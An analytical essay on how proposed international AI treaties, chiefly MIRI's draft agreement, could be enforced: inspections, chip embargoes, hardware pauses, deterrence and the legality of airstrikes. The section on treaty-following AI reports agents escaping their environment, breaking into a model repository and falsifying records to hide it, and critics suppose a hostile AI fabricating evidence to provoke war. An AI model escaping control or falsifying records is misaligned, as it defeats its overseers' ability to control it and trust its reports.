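| Consultation | State X acknowledges a complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days | Any party may complain | Nothing |
| Inspection | State X opens the site within 24 hours | A majority of the council | Nothing |
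| Ruling | The council may order closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend force | A majority of the council | Nothing |
| Sanctions | Governments restrict trade, assets or visas, or appeal to the Security Council | Each government | Nothing |
| Protective Action | A party sabotages, seizes or destroys the AI hardware | The party that acts | Refrain from reprisals |
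| Public statement | The acting party publishes its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping | The party that acts | Nothing |
| Review | The council judges whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted | The council | Nothing |

No step requires a government to contribute forces. Even against states outside the agreement, Article I requires parties only to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures, so a government can comply by not interfering.

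Chips are the main exception to this freedom. Parties may sell AI chips only with the agency's authorisation, which it normally gives for sales to other parties. By refusing to authorise sales to State X, the agency could impose an embargo that every other party would be legally bound to follow. The draft does not list this among its penalties, but it might be more effective than those it does list, because it would not depend on governments agreeing to act after the breach.

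The deadlines are very short for arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days to answer a request for clarification, and the MIRI draft allows five. The council then spends up to 24 hours seeking consensus before it votes, and State X has another 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors could arrive within about a week of the complaint, or in two days if the accuser asked for an inspection immediately. Either would be in time to stop State X's four-month run. But with 10,000 hidden chips, the same run would take less than twelve days, so State X would have finished before the engineer made contact.

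State X could also slow the inspection down by withholding approval of the agency's inspectors, since both the accuser and the accused must approve them. The draft tries to prevent such disputes by keeping lists of approved inspectors ready. A country need not accept more than 20 surprise inspections a year unless the council raises the limit. Governments might also be reluctant to request a surprise inspection, as they have been under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

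Under the ruling clause, the council can "require" State X to accept more monitoring or give up its chips, but it can only "call for" sanctions and "recommend" force. If State X refused to give up the chips, nobody would be responsible for collecting them. The clause also sets no minimum response, so the council could find a serious breach and order only extra cameras. The clause's examples do not include milder penalties such as fines or the loss of votes.

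A party can use force without waiting for any of this. *Article XII* allows it to take Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the limits. The acting party judges the evidence, and the article does not define how strong it must be. Other measures should normally come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". If a forbidden run can finish in twelve days, a government could argue that almost every breach is time-sensitive, so the exception might become the usual practice.

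Article XII contains some protections against misuse. The acting party must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. It must stop once the agency certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, or once State X has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware. It may also stop if it judges that the threat has abated. If the council later finds that the action was unjustified, it can use measures from the same list against the state that acted.

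State X has promised not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the article's requirements. But the council decides whether the action met them only afterwards, so State X would have to hold back after an attack on its data centre while the council deliberated. In the US–China version, State X could hardly rely on this review if the attacker was one of the council's two members.

If State X instead tries to leave the agreement, it must give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that time it must remove its large chip clusters and chip-making machines from its territory or disable them under supervision. It remains exposed to Protective Actions after it leaves. This clause addresses a weakness in the Kyoto Protocol, which Canada escaped a penalty under by withdrawing. But the withdrawal process still depends on the departing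 state giving up the hardware that makes leaving worthwhile.

### How the language on force changed

The web version of Article XII "authorizes" Protective Actions and names cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. It invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence may require acting before a superintelligence exists.

The main text of the November 2025 paper is more reserved. Scher and colleagues write that coalition members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" development. This passage does not mention military action, but Article I still refers to Protective Actions under Article XII. They also changed "Treaty" to "Agreement" and "shall not develop" to "does not develop". The new title may allow more routes to adoption, since an American president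 can conclude some binding international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote.

MIRI's summary explicitly allows "targeted cyber or military action" in extreme cases and describes the agreement as acknowledging a right to act. It presents the rest of the agreement, especially verification and dispute settlement, as a way to avoid wars that frightened governments might otherwise start. The conditions on force are essentially those of the web draft: it must be a last resort except in emergencies, and the acting state must explain itself publicly and stop when the danger ends.

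The revision therefore kept the permission to use force, although the tone changed. The larger change is in who reviews the use of force. Fifteen states would judge an American strike on a data centre under the web draft, whereas the revised agreement would have the United States and China judge it by consensus, so the United States could presumably block any finding against itself.

MIRI says its draft treaty mentions force because clear consequences deter better and a written rule can include limits on misuse. Many treaties leave such threats unstated, and the main dispute about the draft is now whether it should do the same.

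### Treaties that rely on audits or trade

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is an earlier and shorter draft. It bans AI systems that require more than an agreed amount of computing power, protects whistleblowers and commits parties to prepare emergency plans. For enforcement, it commits them to negotiate the creation of an international agency. States would accept the ban before they knew what powers the agency would have over them. This might speed up signature, but it would repeat the Kyoto Protocol's mistake of settling enforcement later.

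The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, would let companies train models above a computing threshold if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This power would work quickly against a company whose government supported the treaty, but if the government ordered the company to continue, the institutes could do little except tell the other parties.

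*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, relies instead on trade. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI regulation met common standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them specialised hardware. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026. According to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, he now proposes a standards body that countries could found within months by a summit declaration, as the G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989.

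Members of the body Trager proposes would write its standards into national law. The standards would ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside safety assessments and strict oversight of AI systems that improve AI. The body would check whether each government regulated its own companies properly, rather than inspect the companies itself, and would encourage trade in AI technology only among governments that did. The Financial Action Task Force keeps a grey list for countries with lesser weaknesses as well as its blacklist, which gives it a rough ladder of penalties.

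Certification could work well against governments that are careless or short of money, because it would give them a reason to improve. It would work less well against deliberate cheating, since a body that checks national regulators would not see a programme that the government hid from them. Excluding the United States or China would also hurt the certified countries, which would lose access to many of the best models.

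Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that middle powers begin without the two leading countries. States such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members would jointly admit AI companies to their markets only after safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Customs officers and regulators could apply this rule routinely, without a finding that any state had broken a treaty. Like Macron's idea, it would not cover military systems that are not sold.

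*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026), argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If the first claim is right, an agreement would need lighter penalties, since each side would mainly want reassurance. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that this depends on how much each leader fears a catastrophe and how close the race is.

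A talk on the MIRI proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that a state would gain less by cheating on an AI treaty than on a nuclear one. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, the talk says, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its builder along with everyone else. The speaker concedes that the perceived benefits of AI could still be very high. The argument is also weaker near the draft's limits, because a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might be valuable without being dangerous to its owner, so a government could see a gain in each small violation.

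MIRI does not expect governments to accept its full agreement at once. The summary describes a gradual path that begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The United States and China would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. Next they would negotiate limits that each could verify, and test the inspections together. Only then would they sign a binding agreement. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments planned in September 2026 resembles the early steps. This approach would let them test inspections before relying on them, but they would have no agreed penalties while AI continued to improve.

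### Designing an agreement that needs less punishment

Some proposals are designed to make breaches harder or less tempting, so that states rarely have to punish them. They reduce the need for enforcement but do not eliminate it, because a government can still refuse to cooperate.

| Approach | What prevents most breaches | Who must act if a state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Layered verification | Fear of discovery | Governments willing to impose a penalty |
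| Chips that cannot train large models | The available hardware is too slow | Governments of chip-making countries, by withholding new training chips |
| Shared switches or licences | Chips stop without other states' approval | The state holding the switch, or governments willing to use other means if the violator has bypassed it |
| Denial of supplies | A shortage of chips and machines | Supplier governments, for as long as the refusal lasts |
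| Treaty-Following AI | AI agents refuse forbidden work | Governments that discover altered agents and penalise their owner |

Layered verification uses several methods that fail for different reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device that inspectors attach to chips, and three methods that depend on people, such as encouraging whistleblowers. If each method had a 5 per cent chance of catching a breach in each round, and the six worked independently, together they would have about a 26 per cent chance of catching a breach in each round, just above the 25 per cent needed to deter cheating in the simple two-state game.

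In practice the layers would not be fully independent. Nobody can attach a monitoring device to a chip in an undeclared warehouse, so concealing one site would defeat several methods at once, leaving only intelligence and informers. The MIRI draft therefore gives whistleblowers unusually strong protection. It also protects their families and close associates, cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would silence whistleblowers, and treats retaliation as a breach in itself.

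Hardware could also make a breach physically difficult. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions. These chips would restrict some operations that training needs, so even a large number of them would train a new model very inefficiently. The pause would last about ten years.

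In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the same group suggest that some inference chips could have an approved model built into their circuits. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them because new models soon replace old ones, and a pause would remove that drawback. Governments would phase out existing training chips once enough replacements were available. A violator could probably train a small model on one computer without being noticed, but going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The violator would have to convince everyone that those chips were being used for something else.

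The main weakness is that a state could go on using its existing training chips for several years, so refusing to sell it more would take effect only as they aged. In Gan's model, a secret programme would have caught up with the leader long before then. Halting production would therefore have to be combined with inspections of existing chips and some quicker response to a state that refused inspection.

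MIRI suggests stronger controls in the notes to its web draft than in the articles themselves. The notes mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres. They also describe chips that run only while several countries renew their licences, and data centres located in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. These controls resemble the shared keys that Finke describes.

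The same notes cite an estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and MIRI wrote in 2025 that it knew of no significant progress since. States would also worry that a rival might trigger the controls during an unrelated dispute, or that criminals might find a way to use them. A government determined to cheat would look for ways to replace the controls, so inspectors would still have to check them.

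Simpler limits are available sooner. The MIRI draft lets its agency restrict the speed of connections between chips at declared sites, which would hinder training more than inference because training with current methods needs much faster connections. Inspectors can see the network cables and test their speed. An operator could expel the inspectors and restore the faster connections, but the expulsion would warn other governments.

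Countries can deny supplies to a violator without access to its territory. The MIRI draft normally forbids sales of chips and chip-making machines to non-members. Even for members, it applies closer scrutiny to machines than to chips, because a country could acquire a factory while in the treaty, then leave and make chips for much longer than the few years a chip lasts. Members would benefit from being able to keep and use AI chips under supervision.

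The machines are hard to obtain secretly. The Dutch company ASML ships each of its most advanced machines in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint. ASML depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss, so either country's government could stop a state from expanding its production of advanced chips by refusing exports. This would not affect chips the state already had.

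But an embargo would cost suppliers revenue, and the target might retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that several American chipmakers once earned more in China than at home, and that China responded to American trade pressure by restricting exports of rare earth minerals, of which it controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply. Earlier American tariffs had limited effect because companies rerouted their supply chains. Rerouting would be harder for equipment that only one company makes, but a long embargo would give the target a strong reason to build its own.

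This mutual dependence might help enforce an agreement between the United States and China. Each could threaten to withhold something the other's chip industry needs, so neither would have to rely on a third party to punish a breach. The threat would be expensive to carry out, and it would weaken if either country found another source.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, proposes building treaty compliance into AI models. States would write a treaty whose rules apply to AI agents, and developers would design the agents to follow it whatever their users ordered. If a state told a team of agents to prepare a training run that the treaty banned, they would check the order against the treaty and refuse. This safeguard would become more valuable as governments relied on agents for programming and research, because a secret project would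 need enough people to do the work without them.

Developers cannot yet guarantee such obedience. Actualno reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their controlled environment in spring 2026, broke into the model repository Hugging Face and falsified records to hide what they had done. An agent that evades its own developer's rules might evade a treaty too. An honest agent could also misread an ambiguous clause, and governments that disagreed about the clause might train their agents to interpret it differently.

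Even a reliable agent would restrain a government only while that government kept using it. State X could retrain the model, run an older one without the restriction, or build its own. Other parties would need access to State X's systems to learn which version it was using, and State X might refuse because the same systems could be running military operations.

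## Does an AI treaty need armed force promised in advance?

An AI treaty could involve armed force at three levels. Members might only keep the means to destroy a violator's data centre and be ready to use them. The treaty might also state when they may do so. Members might go further and pledge specific forces before any violation. The arguments for keeping force available are much stronger than the arguments for pledging it, though advocates and critics often treat the three levels together.

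### The argument for an open threat

The best-known advocate of armed enforcement is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. He declined to sign a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, because he thought it asked for too little. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wanted the members to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. He later explained that he meant conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk he would accept was retaliation by the country they struck.

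His argument depends on his expectation that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. He argues that developers cannot yet give such a system the goals they want, and that a fatal mistake would leave nobody to try again.

If that is right, a ban with gaps fails. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky imagines that only Iceland allows the forbidden data centres, and a superintelligence built there kills people everywhere. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would delay the disaster slightly, but it would not save 5 per cent of the victims.

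He wrote the 2026 post after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and much of it condemns violence by individuals. He argues that private attacks are frightening and also futile, because the chips and researchers would go to another company. He considers force used by states under a law different if people can learn the rule and obey it. Just as people who pay their taxes need not fear the police, a government that built no secret data centre would not need to fear missile strikes under the treaty.

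An open threat should also make war by mistake less likely. Yudkowsky suggests that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took polite British warnings for weakness, and that Saddam Hussein similarly misread the United States before invading Kuwait in 1990. If North Korea built an illegal data centre, Yudkowsky would have diplomats say bluntly that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site unless North Korea closed it.

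The Polish example is a poor one because Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence five months before the invasion, and Hitler knew about the threat but did not believe it. As one reader commented on the post, he relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who was convinced that the British were bluffing. The German embassy in London also fed Hitler translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. Kuwait fits better, because the American ambassador told Saddam a week before the invasion that her government had no opinion on Arab border disputes. A clear threat can inform a leader who doesn't know that others will fight, but it does less to persuade one who expects them to back down.

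### How much depends on the extinction premise

People who think building superintelligence would be suicide expect a treaty to need force only rarely. According to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, leaders who understood the danger would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. The threat of force is for the occasional leader who sees, say, a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

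Critics reply that governments frightened enough to make such threats would have better options, such as spending trillions on safety research and cutting a defiant country off from chips and finance. Governments that do not share the fear will never threaten war over a data centre. The threat is therefore most useful when most great powers are frightened and a single government is not.

AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A 10 per cent chance is alarming for a technology, but it is well below Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

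As a rough calculation, suppose an airstrike has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a forbidden training run and a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The expected death toll from that war is then 5 per cent of humanity.

| Chance that the run would kill everyone | Average share of humanity the strike saves | Average share it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% | 5% |
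| 6.25% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 5% |

With these numbers, the strike is worthwhile only if the run has more than about a 6 per cent chance of killing everyone. That threshold applies to the particular run, not to AI development as a whole. Companies have already exceeded the training limit in MIRI's draft many times without killing anybody. A president could believe that AI will eventually cause extinction and still judge that the next illegal run is almost certainly harmless. A strike would then serve more to protect the rule than to avert an immediate disaster. Governments punish small breaches to protect rules, but they would find it much harder to justify risking a nuclear war for that purpose.

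### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Critics of the 2026 post argue that powerful or determined governments ignore treaties when it suits them, citing North Korea's bomb and the Budapest Memorandum. Defenders answer that the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have slowed North Korea, which first tested a bomb 21 years after joining. They add that neither case seemed to threaten the survival of the governments that failed to act. The second answer is stronger, because the 1994 bargain with the United States explains much of North Korea's delay and an AI violator might need only months.

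The likely enforcers also have a record of backing down from threats. Critics say modern diplomats habitually make the largest possible threat, then settle for part of it and declare success. Defenders reply that states also enforce their domestic laws unevenly, and that this doesn't make those laws meaningless. Some international enforcement has lasted, such as the decades of sanctions on Iran.

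A government's willingness to impose sanctions is weak evidence that it would bomb a strong opponent. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied whether to attack China's nuclear sites and approached the Soviet Union about acting together. The Soviets were not interested, and President Lyndon Johnson decided against attacking alone, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

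Threatening force is more dangerous if the violator already has nuclear weapons. One critic imagines China giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. He puts the chance that Washington would comply below 1 per cent, because complying would invite further demands. The United States would more probably speed up its research and hide its data centres. China would then have to reveal that it was bluffing or risk nuclear war.

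Yudkowsky's own example is less frightening, because the United States and China would be acting together against North Korea. He doubts that North Korea would respond by firing one of its roughly 50 nuclear weapons, since its leaders would not survive. That seems reasonable, but it offers no reassurance if the violator is the United States or China, the countries most likely to have the chips for a large training run.

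Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either of those countries going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, but President Kennedy had clear evidence from photographs of the missile sites. Evidence that an AI had begun to improve itself would probably be harder to interpret, and it might come too late.

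The evidence could also be wrong. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq mostly no longer had. Critics add that a hostile AI system might fabricate signs of a secret data centre to provoke a war between its opponents.

Another objection is that a flawed treaty would stop cautious companies while a government like Russia's continued in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Defenders think a violator would need about a decade to catch up, but Gan's model suggests a year or less. Critics also expect violators to hide training by spreading it over ordinary servers in many places, while defenders doubt that such a network could train a frontier model without becoming large enough to notice.

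Promising airstrikes does not answer this objection, because states cannot bomb sites they have not found. The threat might even encourage violators to hide their chips more carefully.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A treaty threatening unlawful airstrikes could therefore conflict with the Charter even if no one carried them out.

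The Charter has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state must wait for the first blow:

- On the strictest reading, it must, because the article mentions only an attack that occurs.
- Many lawyers would allow a strike against an attack that is about to happen. They follow Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who objected after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in American waters in 1837. He wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".
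- In its 2002 security strategy, the United States claimed a wider right to act even if the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. Most governments have not accepted this.

In 2004 a panel that advised the UN Secretary-General concluded that a state could strike first against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it, but should take more distant dangers to the Security Council.

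A forbidden training run fits none of these readings well. The developer is not attacking anyone and may believe the model is safe, and the danger might be months away.

The legal idea of necessity comes closer to justifying force that wasn't agreed in advance. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and Britain bombed the Liberian-registered wreck to burn off its oil. The International Law Commission later cited this as an example of a state protecting an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. But the commission does not accept necessity as an excuse for aggression, and bombing a wreck is very different from bombing a working data centre in another country.

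The nearest military precedent is Israel's airstrike of 7 June 1981 on Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel said it was defending itself against a future Iraqi bomb. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, called it a serious threat to the IAEA's safeguards and recognised Iraq's right to compensation. But the Council imposed no penalty, so a government could conclude that the consequences of an unlawful strike are tolerable. The United States voted in favour on the ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left room for a later strike after diplomacy had failed.

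Yudkowsky cites the attack on Osirak as a success because without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. But in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's weapons effort had been hesitant before 1981, and that the attack led Saddam to begin a determined secret programme. Inspectors missed this work throughout the 1980s. A violator of an AI treaty could likewise respond to an attack by replacing one large data centre with several hidden ones.

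Scher and colleagues list other precedents for their clause on Protective Actions, including the strikes on Iran in 2025 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. They say these cases show what states are able to do, whether or not the operations succeeded. The cases do not settle whether such actions are legal. The Security Council authorised neither operation, and no government has officially admitted to Stuxnet.

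The clearest lawful route is through the Security Council. If its five permanent members shared Yudkowsky's fear, they could authorise strikes on any country, whether or not it had joined the treaty. That would remove most of the legal problem, unless the violator was a permanent member or was protected by one.

### Testing the clause that strikes are not aggression

Under MIRI's draft, members promise not to regard a justified Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. The effect of that promise depends on which country the missiles hit.

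| Target | What the clause achieves | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Current member | The target agreed beforehand to accept a justified strike | Whether a state can validly consent to a future attack, and whether this one is justified |
| Former member | Remaining members agree that they may still strike | The target is no longer bound by its own promise |
| Country that never joined | Members agree not to punish the attacker | The target keeps its right to defend itself and to seek allies |

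The last row reflects Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. If the imagined twelve states bombed a data centre in a thirteenth, that state could treat the bombing as an armed attack, whatever the twelve had agreed to call it. Critics also consider it unfair to enforce a treaty against states that have not signed it. In their example, Uganda, a non-signatory, trains a model to find cures for local diseases and receives an ultimatum from countries whose rules it had no part in writing. Yudkowsky answers that a product able to kill people on the other side of the planet is no longer a domestic matter. But in 2023 he accepted that most international agreements bind only those who sign, and he called a threat against outsiders extraordinary.

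Advance consent to the use of force against current members of a treaty has a precedent. The African Union's founding treaty allows the organisation to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to send it without the government's agreement. The heads of state declined to do so the following month. Burundi had accepted the rule when it joined, and the decision belonged to the whole organisation, whereas MIRI's draft leaves it to a single government.

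That also undermines Yudkowsky's case for predictable force. A government cannot be sure of avoiding an attack if its rival decides what counts as credible evidence. A Russian reader commenting on his post made a related point: some states write their laws so broadly that everybody breaks them, so trying to obey them is no protection.

The draft forbids members to use a strike as a pretext for taking territory, but similar wording failed in Cyprus. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone if joint action proved impossible, but only to restore the order the treaty had created. Turkey invoked this right in July 1974, when it invaded five days after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Turkish troops still occupy the north of the island.

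Members also cannot bind how others judge their use of force. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty, and the Security Council decides for itself whether an act is aggression. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists bombardment of another state's territory as an example. MIRI's drafters acknowledge in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that they are not well versed in international law and expect experts to review the text. A revised clause could still have political value if it discouraged members from joining the fight on the target's side.

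### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of attack could restrain AI development even without a treaty. It predicts that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world with AI, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Because states would know this, the paper argues, none would make the attempt. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

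Hendrycks and colleagues think that states already deter one another by threatening sabotage, and that this deterrence does not depend on a long treaty. They also argue that states will break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. Even without a treaty, they want governments to explain to one another how their responses would escalate, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war.

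The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows with a simple formula. A nuclear first strike pays only if its prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π

where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the attacker has an even chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth more than 102. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must be worth more than 910. Countries that can hide their missiles in submarines make π very small, and so make a first strike irrational.

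The loser of an AI race would have no such protection. In the model, the winner dominates it in every field, so it cannot retaliate. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser shares the disaster. Each side therefore has a reason to move first, because waiting is not safe. The threat of retaliation cannot deter the winner, but MAIM relies on stopping the project before it finishes, which requires early detection.

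Several critics doubt that states could detect a project in time. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that AI development has no clear line that everyone would notice a rival crossing, and that it is hard to see inside a rival's laboratory or identify a saboteur. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the difficulty of observing a rival's progress. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the proposal describes the rivalry correctly, but the limits the proposal sets are unclear, states cannot monitor them, and the threats behind them may not be credible.

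In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that states will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this temptation into deterrence. That is a fair answer to anyone who hopes that sabotage will not happen, but it also implies that deterrence needs arrangements that the rivals would have to agree on, or at least both understand. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, likewise argue that stability depends on whether each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

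Better security for AI projects could make the arrangement more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if these projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missile attacks would be the only threat left. A state could then no longer start with a small, deniable response.

American policy might also undermine MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends deterring attacks on American AI infrastructure by committing to specific responses, such as sanctions. If this worked, China would lose the threat of sabotage that is supposed to restrain the United States under MAIM.

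A treaty could repair some of these weaknesses. A limit stated in FLOP is much clearer than a rule against seeking dominance, and inspectors can report what satellites cannot detect. Because MIRI's draft sets short deadlines, frightened governments might wait for a ruling before attacking. Fear of sabotage could also give governments a reason to accept the inspectors.

### Three claims about force

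The arguments for armed enforcement support some commitments better than others.

| Claim | Main support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Force must be possible | One breach might be irreversible, and sanctions could arrive too late | Using force against a nuclear power might be worse than the breach |
| The treaty must mention force | Violators may otherwise misjudge the response, and a text can set limits on attackers | The clause may be unlawful, and could deter governments from joining |
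| Members must pledge forces | Enforcers often retreat, or wait for others to act | Governments have refused such pledges for a century |

If a breach of an AI treaty could cause human extinction, later punishment could not undo it, so someone must be able to physically stop it. Shared off switches could do this without missiles, but a host government might bypass them. Anyone who accepts the extinction premise would therefore still want force in reserve. The United States and China already have that force, with or without a treaty.

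Yudkowsky's points about miscalculation and predictability favour telling potential violators what to expect, but they do not show that the treaty itself should do so. The treaty could define a breach exactly, and member governments could explain in speeches or private messages how they might respond. MIRI's draft spells out the threat, whereas *AI Security Priorities* proposes a detailed but largely classified plan for officials and a public statement that is "deliberately less specific".

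That division would suit an AI treaty better than MIRI's clause does. Most of the benefit of clarity comes from knowing exactly what is forbidden and how quickly inspectors will report violations. Publishing a list of possible attacks adds less, particularly if the attacking state decides when the conditions are met. A vague response makes it easier for a violator to hope nothing will happen, and a government that shares Yudkowsky's premise might reasonably reject that risk.

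Neither Yudkowsky's argument nor the case for MAIM requires anyone to pledge forces. Both depend on frightened great powers using the weapons they already own. A pledge would answer the objection that enforcers back down, but only if it made retreat difficult, as NATO did by stationing troops where the fighting would begin. Assigning aircraft to an AI treaty would not make retreat difficult, because governments could keep them grounded as easily as any others.

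A promise by the permanent members of the UN Security Council not to veto action against a state that inspectors had found in breach might be more useful than a promise of troops. It would open the lawful route to sanctions and, as a last resort, to force. France and Mexico proposed a similar restraint for mass atrocities in 2015, and more than a hundred governments have supported it, though the United States, Russia and China have not.
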